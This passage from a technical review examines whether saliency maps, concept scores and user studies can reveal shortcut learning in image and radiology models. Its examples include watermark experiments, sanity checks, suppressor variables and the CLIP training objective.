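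The researchers also used the contribution maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions without retraining. For faces, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly shuffled maps left it at about 21%. For chest X-rays, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The signs of an effusion and of a patient's sex overlap in X-rays, unlike hair and the lower face in photographs, so reducing a region's influence removes some of both.

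OSCAR assumes that each region shows the same body part in every scan and that the attribution method is reasonably faithful. It also assumes that the baseline relies less on the shortcut than the test model does, although the baseline may still use it to some extent. Because OSCAR works with medians over a dataset, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of images. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent. However, the experiments used up to 256 regions, while a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map usually has only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions will often have similar scores and the p-values may be too small.

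OSCAR also requires the user to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. That attribute could in principle be the hospital, but OSCAR could not have audited the COVID-19 detectors with their original data. All the positive scans came from one source and the negative scans from another, so a balanced baseline was impossible.

### Reports that do not depend on the scan

Newer medical models often write a report instead of a single diagnosis. The usual measures compare this report with a radiologist's, so a lucky guess about a common finding counts as a success. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tests whether individual statements in the report depend on visible signs of disease. It uses two collections of chest X-rays with boxes marking the findings, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, and covers some of the marked findings.

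Researchers look for two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after they have covered it. In a contextual shortcut, the model gets worse at detecting a finding that is still visible when they cover other diseases in the scan. Direct shortcuts are the clearer fault, because related diseases can be legitimate evidence when a finding is faint.

Both failures varied considerably in extent across eight vision-language models and across datasets. The models that wrote the best reports were not always the ones whose statements depended most on the right regions. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that answer questions about scans.

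If a model still reports a finding after someone covers it in the scan, a blank image can help show whether the model is using another part of the scan or relying on a language prior. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) gives examples in which five systems, including MedVersa-7B, described abnormal findings when given a blank image. A model can also rely on the text it has already written instead of the scan. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and Subramanian in which the advantage of a real image over a blank one shrank as the model received more of the preceding report.

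In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) cover the relevant region of a scan, cover an irrelevant region, or substitute another patient's scan with the same label. An answer based on the disease should change after the first edit but not after the other two. Some models without access to the image were about as accurate as models that received it, but only models that used the image performed as well as radiologists.

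## A watermark experiment that tests the maps themselves

In most of the cases so far, someone suspected a shortcut after seeing high attribution scores on a tag, a marker or a background. The assumption is that the scores would have been lower if the network had not learned to use the cue. Researchers can test this by keeping the picture the same and changing the network.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

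Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests cannot reveal what a network has learned.

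Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no neural network.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same for LRP.

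Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Take four pixels of a white digit on black, with values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the gradients are 0.5, −2, 1 and −1, the products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.8. If the gradients are instead random, say 3, −1, −1.2 and 0.7, the products are 0, 0, −1.08 and 0.56. The signs have flipped, but a map of absolute values still shows the digit because the black pixels score zero whatever their gradients are.

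A network with random weights is an extreme comparison, though. A method could pass these tests and still produce similar maps for two well-trained networks when only one of them uses a shortcut.

### Cats, dogs and a translucent logo

In *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made this closer comparison. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection that differed only in their watermarks. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top, with a logo and some text. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

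They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five starting points per split, and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC for ranking dogs above cats.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on 50% of both | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
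| 50% of both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned a shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which was the only change to the data. It fell less on pictures without watermarks, probably because a cat could no longer be ranked above a dog due to its watermark.

### The watermark's share of the map

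To compare the maps, Clark and colleagues defined the relative importance of the watermarked area, or RIW:

RIW = [(1/|W|) Σ_{p∈W} aₚ] / [(1/D) Σₚ aₚ].

Here aₚ is the absolute score of pixel p, averaged over its three colour values, W is the set of watermark pixels, and D is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark pixels have the same average score as the picture as a whole. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, about 12%, so an RIW of 2 means that it accounts for about 24% of the total absolute score.

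They computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark and measured the same pixels each time. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the RIW should have been clearly highest for the networks with the shortcut. If the RIW depended on novelty, it should have been high only for the networks trained without watermarks. If it depended on salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture, it should have been high for all the networks.

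The table gives the average RIW for cat pictures. Deconvolution is an older method related to the gradient, and Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients. The last two rows involve no network; one uses an edge filter, and the other uses the picture's brightness as the map.

| Method | Watermark shown, trained on 80%/20% | Watermark shown, trained on 50%/50% | Watermark shown, trained on none | No watermark shown, any training |
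|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Picture itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

The RIW was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without, regardless of how the network was trained. It was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark and so could not have learned to associate it with dogs. Results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random place.

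Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark used in training was informative or uninformative explained 2% to 3%. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience.

The high scores from networks trained without watermarks are partly justified, however. These networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats did. The watermark therefore affected their output, and apparently made animals look slightly more like cats to them. So a faithful map should give the watermark some score, even though the networks had not learned a shortcut.

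### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

The watermark was both bright and full of edges. To separate these properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 was the darkest and 0 the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before.

Gradient SHAP and the ε rule of LRP now scored the watermark area lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two kinds of network trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still scored the area higher when the watermark was present, as the edge filter did.

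We would expect this reversal from methods that multiply by the input. Suppose a watermark pixel has brightness 0.9 and a gradient of 2, so its product is 1.8. After inversion its brightness is 0.1 and, if the network computes the same function, its gradient is −2, so the product is −0.2. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with its baseline, except that here the pixels that were white before inversion score zero after it.

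In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and in a third they gave every picture the same distribution of lightness. The networks trained on the first version again learned a shortcut, with an AUC of 0.97 on data altered the same way and 0.64 when lightness was uninformative.

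Each picture consisted of separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, so the researchers could measure how much of the attribution went to lightness. For a network with the shortcut, a dark picture is as informative as a bright one, so both should score high. But for every method except Deconvolution, bright pictures scored higher than normal ones and dark pictures scored lower, whatever the training. Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the networks with the shortcut, as a good method should. It distinguished the networks much less well in the watermark study, so this success may not carry over to other cues.

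### Suppressor variables

A network can also have a good reason to use a feature that says nothing about the label, such as the brightness of the sky when it cancels out the effect of the weather on an animal's brightness. Suppose the label z is +1 or −1, η is random noise, and the network receives

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The second input, x₂, is pure noise, so a classifier that received only x₂ would have to guess. But the best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals the label z exactly. If x₁ is −1, for example, then z is +1 when x₂ is −2 and −1 when x₂ is 0. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

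When z = 1 and η = −2, the inputs are −1 and −2 and the output is 1. As with the animal and the sky, the two gradients are equal in size. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, as if the noise were the only evidence for the correct answer. If the second input were η/3, the best model would be x₁ − 3x₂, which puts three times as much weight on the noise as on the signal.

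Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores for a similar problem with normally distributed noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated. So did a deletion test, since removing x₂ makes the predictions worse. The methods that gave it zero all used statistics of the training data. One scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. For x₂, this is the covariance of η and z, which is zero.

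Whether a nonzero score is wrong depends on what "important" means. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish influence on the model from a statistical relation to the label. Their example is a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in both sexes, although the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model would subtract the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who saw a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex. The score would still be faithful to the model, whose output does depend on sex.

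In the cat and dog pictures, the watermark could have been a suppressor for the networks trained with it on half of each class. Where the watermark covers an animal, a network might use other parts of the logo to work out what is underneath. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a network would be a mistake, and these networks kept their AUC of 0.89 with or without watermarks. But suppression cannot explain the overall pattern, because the networks trained without watermarks scored higher.

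An intervention can tell a suppressor from a shortcut if it changes the picture realistically. Setting x₂ to zero in the example changes the output from 1 to −1, so blanking out the suppressor would make it look like a shortcut. Adding a real disturbance of 3 to the scene raises both x₁ and x₂ by 3 and leaves the output at 1. Pasting a complete watermark onto a picture is more like adding the disturbance, so a network that only compensates for watermarks should give the same answer as before.

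### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that high scores on a watermark are not enough to diagnose a shortcut. The watermark's scores were similar or higher in networks without the shortcut, so a user with one network and one map could not have told whether that network had the shortcut. Clark and colleagues also conclude that the maps are largely independent of the model, but the evidence for this broader claim is weaker.

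The figure of 2% to 3% is low partly because Clark and colleagues calculated it from pictures with and without watermarks together, so the large difference between those two sets counts as variation that training fails to explain. For the αβ rule on cat pictures, the average scores were 2.11 and 1.77 with a watermark and 1.01 and 0.99 without. Even if every picture had scored exactly its group's average, training would have explained only 3.4% of the variation. On watermarked pictures alone, the reported averages and standard errors imply that training explained roughly 10% to 20% for every method but Deconvolution. All five methods gave an informative watermark more importance than an uninformative one, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The effect is still too small to be of much use with a single picture, because the scores of the two kinds of network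 overlap.

RIW uses absolute scores, which may hide a larger difference between the networks. A network with the shortcut should treat the watermark as evidence for a dog, while the networks trained without it seem to have treated it as weak evidence for a cat. RIW ignores this difference in sign, although the signs changed most in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Signed maps might therefore separate the networks better, but *Feature salience* does not report that comparison.

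The study also covered only one fairly small network design and left every method at its default settings. Clark and colleagues argue that tuning usually requires knowing which region is correct. That is fair, but the results with inverted colours show how much the scores depended on the baseline. The study did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the methods that had clearly passed the sanity checks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small test with a white square planted in the corner of car pictures. Grad-CAM was the better detector of that shortcut when the square was missing, because its map still pointed to the corner.

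Other experiments have found that maps do change with training. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) divided pictures into named parts, such as "mane" or "watermark", and ranked the parts by average LRP score. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on varying shares of the zebra pictures, and report that the method detected the shortcut even when a small fraction of the pictures had a watermark. They also compared two networks that recognised actions such as climbing and fishing. The maps for the network trained on more varied surroundings gave the person more importance in all three actions they examined.

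Hinns and Martens averaged the signed scores within each part before taking the absolute value, so scores of 3 and −3 cancelled out. RIW would count both as 3. This may be one reason their measure responded more to training, although the networks and pictures also differed. They also warn that a score means little unless it is compared with another model's score. Achara and colleagues built OSCAR around such a comparison. When two networks receive the same pictures, salience is the same for both, so it cannot explain a difference between their maps.

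The horse case also remains valid. *Feature salience* presents it as a highlighted tag that turned out to be more common in one class, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out, pasted it onto a car and compared accuracy with and without it. Salience cannot explain their maps either, because the neural network's map of the same picture had its high scores on the horse and rider. The horse case did not establish how often a highlighted tag would be a false alarm.

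### A graded test of reliance on real features

Clark and colleagues compared networks with and without a shortcut. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the shortcut's strength and asked whether attribution to real features fell as the networks relied more on the planted cue.

Their method scores concepts that a user names, such as "smiling", instead of pixels. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, finds the 50 pictures in a collection that best fit the concept and the patches where it appears in each. The method hides those patches, typically about 7% of the picture, and records the fall in the classifier's predicted probability. This is a form of occlusion in which the user chooses the region with words. The concept's score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so concepts with erratic results score lower.

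Tokas and colleagues added a solid block to some of the training pictures, always in the same place but in a different colour for each class. They trained separate classifiers with the share of marked pictures set at every ten points from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the classifiers became more accurate on pictures with the block than on clean ones. The researchers then averaged the absolute scores of 26 concepts for a set of faces and 103 concepts for a set of everyday scenes.

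The table gives the correlation between the average score and the accuracy gap, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy with the block. The correlation should be strongly positive, because both the score and the gap should fall as the shortcut takes over. TCAV, an older method, measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in the network's activations that represents a concept. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier using concepts, then reads that model's weights.

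| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek gave a strong positive correlation on both sets. The paper describes the calculation inconsistently. One passage describes a correlation with clean accuracy over four shares, but the p-values fit a calculation over the eleven shares. PCBM with ResNet-18 did worst on faces because its weights became very large when every training picture had the block.

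These results support measuring attribution by intervention. They are also less surprising than the correlations make them seem, since a classifier that has stopped using faces will hardly react to a hidden smile. The test included none of the pixel methods that Clark and colleagues examined, so it does not show whether those would have followed the same trend.

It also measured how far the scores for real features fell, not whether the method found the block. A user with only one classifier could not tell whether its scores for smiles and hair were low, or what had replaced those features. To find the block, the user would have to think of it and name it as a concept. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot test concepts without a location, such as lighting, so it could not have examined the lightness shortcut.

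## Whether people can find a shortcut they were not told about

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known evidence that explanations can help people notice a cue they had missed. The evidence comes from a small study that used a husky and wolf classifier.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a classifier trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there was not, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students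 said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which show the image patches that most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

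At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it the second time. But the test was easy, because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the fault, the snow was in plain view, and both mistakes pointed to it. Nearly half of the students named the snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

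Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version with 242 people in separate groups, measuring understanding instead of trust. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, and in most groups with maps as well, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so someone who always named the animal would score 50%. In another experiment, 241 people did the same for an ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the third round.

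| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 58.8% |
| A map that ignores the network | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 62.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 54.1% |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict the snow classifier's outputs. No method helped them predict the fox classifier's. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which part of an image the network uses but not what it uses there, which is enough when the cue is snow but not when it is something about a fox's ears. The fox classifier is closer to what a developer usually faces, since nobody had planted a cue in it.

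### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In both husky studies, the cue was visible in the pictures people examined. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also covers users who see only pictures without such a cue. Its example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

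They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In the faulty networks' training data, one class carried a cue: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took pictures without it that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the target class:

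spurious score = P(f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j).

Here f(x) is the class the network chooses, c is the cue and j is the target class. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.10 for every class and all three cues.

The researchers then compared attribution maps. Let Mₛ(x) be the spurious network's map for a picture x, Mₙ(x) the normal network's map, and G an ideal map that highlights only the cue. S is the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical ones. The three measures are:

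- **Detection of a known cue**, S(Mₛ(x + c), G). A high value means that the spurious network's map highlights the cue when the cue is present.
- **Similarity when the cue is absent**, S(Mₛ(x), Mₙ(x)). A high value means that maps of clean pictures would not alert anybody to the fault.
- **False alarms**, S(Mₙ(x + c), Mₛ(x + c)). A high value means that a sound network's map looks like a faulty one's.

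The scores below are averages over the three tasks, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Known cue, tag | Known cue, blur | Cue absent, tag | Cue absent, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
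| Guided Backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps detected the tag but not the blur. Guided Backpropagation seems to be the best detector, but it failed the 2018 sanity checks and has the worst false alarm scores here, so it may just be outlining the tag.

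The figures for the other two cues are less certain. For bone age, scores for detecting the blur range from 0.13 to 0.21 in the first set, but from 0.49 to 0.92 in a second set in the paper's appendix. The stripe has scores only in the second set: 0.78 for the gradient, 0.68 for SmoothGrad, 0.59 for Integrated Gradients and 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation.

The false alarms are easier to see when the normal network's map is compared directly with the ideal map G. For the tag, the similarity between these two maps ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal networks (0.76) than for the networks that relied on the tag (0.71). *Feature salience* later found much the same with its watermark.

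Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean pictures do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Their scores only partly support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.36 to 0.38 with the tag, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Two sound networks will also produce somewhat different maps, and without a score for such a pair it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the tag. The engineer in the example has only one network and cannot make the comparison anyway.

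*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a red patch. The classifier mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and a Grad-CAM map of that picture could not reveal the cue because the patch was absent. The paper's method looked for the training picture with the most influence on the mistake and mapped which of its pixels mattered, and the red patch stood out. This is a promising way to find a cue that is missing from the test picture, although the patch was again large, bright and deliberately added.

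A user who looks at maps one by one may also never come across the cue. If 2% of pictures have a tag, somebody who inspects 20 at random has a 33% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). For a tag as common as the one on the horse photographs, the chance is 99%. Grouping similar maps by computer, as in the horse study, is one way to improve the odds. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed another, which picks a small set V of examples that maximises

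Σⱼ Iⱼ · [feature j appears in the explanation of some example in V].

Iⱼ is the overall importance of feature j, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. An example that repeats features already covered adds nothing, so the user sees more of the classifier's rules in the same time. Choosing examples this way helped people pick the better of two text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues left its use on images to later work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

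### Ratings with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues.

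Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
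| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lead people to rate the spurious model low and still rate the normal model high. Without a warning, no group's median rating for the spurious model fell below the neutral 3, and with a warning, only the TCAV group's did. TCAV requires someone to name each concept in advance, so it is least applicable when the cue is unknown.

The explanations seem to have had some effect even on people without a warning. All three kinds lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so the maps and concept scores apparently made some people more doubtful about the spurious model in particular. The influential pictures lowered both ratings, which looks more like general scepticism. Medians on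 a five-point scale are crude, however. In the group that saw only predictions, people with a warning preferred the spurious model to the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

The ratings do not show how many participants found the cue, because someone could suspect the tag and still give a 3, or give a 2 for an unrelated reason. The husky study instead asked participants what the classifier was using.

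In the user study of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked the concepts that an image classifier should not use. Their instructions first warned them about a model that had learned to associate snow with wolves. One of the study's two classifiers also had suspicious concepts deliberately added to its list. Good performance on such a task would show that people can reject bad cues when asked to, which is easier than discovering them unprompted.

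### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information about unknown cues, even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the explained network relies on a spurious cue.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the judge on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the judge's accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

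The idea comes from information theory. If the judge is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

1 − D(Pₛ, Pₙ),

where Pₛ and Pₙ are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal networks, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In practice the judges were not good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

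The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients. The columns for unrelated pictures show the hardest case, in which the picture has no cue and its shape comes from a class that never had the cue in training.

| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
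| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with a method that extracts named concepts. The perfect scores on 3dshapes are striking because Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of unrelated pictures that would reveal the cue.

They also criticise the measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a test with artificial maps, the similarity score for an absent cue was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise, while the judge's accuracy was 82% with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise. The score was evidently of little use on those pictures. This result does not carry over directly to photographs and X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found that two unrelated natural images usually score below 0.005.

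The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps contain a trace of the shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues show that people do not reliably act on it. The weak similarity between maps of clean pictures in the earlier study also fits the later finding. But the cue was unknown to the judge only in a limited sense, because the judge was trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same cue used in the test. A developer who suspected a cue strongly enough to train all those networks could instead paste it into some pictures and see whether the output changed. The judge also outputs only yes or no, so the developer would still have to find out what the cue was. A judge trained on squares and stripes that could recognise a network relying on noise would be much better evidence, but the paper does not report such a test.

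### Seeing a cue without objecting to it

People may also notice what a model uses and see nothing wrong with it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five other photographs served as the explanation. They all matched the original in the features the AI used and varied in the others. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

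| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so an AI that kept it constant should have received lower ratings. Its ratings were instead slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same and 5 preferred it to vary. When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, even though losing the relevant feature and keeping the irrelevant one is what a shortcut would look like.

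An instruction video had told participants that an AI whose explanation pictures were too similar might fail elsewhere. The repeated backgrounds were also easy to spot. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because it did not matter to the danger, instead of asking what the AI had learned. The AI was not real, and the participants were novices, so railway or AI specialists might do better.

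The way an explanation presents its information can help somewhat. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models, rather than maps over images. Explicitly showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, but raised perceived bias by only 0.22 and lowered trust by only 0.26.

Expertise in the subject is not enough either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the predictions came with image explanations. The difference of about two points could be due to chance, though the confidence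 interval allows for the explanations helping by up to 7 points. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but a doctor asked to diagnose a patient, as these clinicians were, may not stop to audit the model.

Software can check more consistently than a busy reader can whether an attribution map highlights a sensible place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tried this on 303,768 decisions by each of two networks trained on NIH X-rays. They divided the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. Adding this ratio to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting wrong decisions by more than 0.011.

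For one network, using the ratio made errors harder to predict at two hospitals in Vietnam. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so the rule learned at the training hospital was wrong there. Not all of these errors came from shortcuts, and the ratio cannot detect a misleading cue inside the chest. But a reader who trusts a prediction because the map highlights the lungs is relying on much the same check.

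## CLIP models that match text, logos and surroundings

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed set of classes from labelled pictures. CLIP instead learned from captions, 400 million of them according to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Developers then reuse CLIP for many other tasks, so a cue that helped it with captions can become a shortcut in a truck detector or a medical diagnosis.

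### Why the captions reward logos

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers F_I, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding F_T of the same length. The match between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

S = F_I · F_T / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖).

Training uses batches of N images with their N captions. If Sᵢⱼ is the match between image i and caption j, both networks adjust their weights to minimise

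L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ln(exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ)) + ln(exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ/τ))].

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The number τ, which CLIP also learns, sets how much small differences in S change these probabilities.

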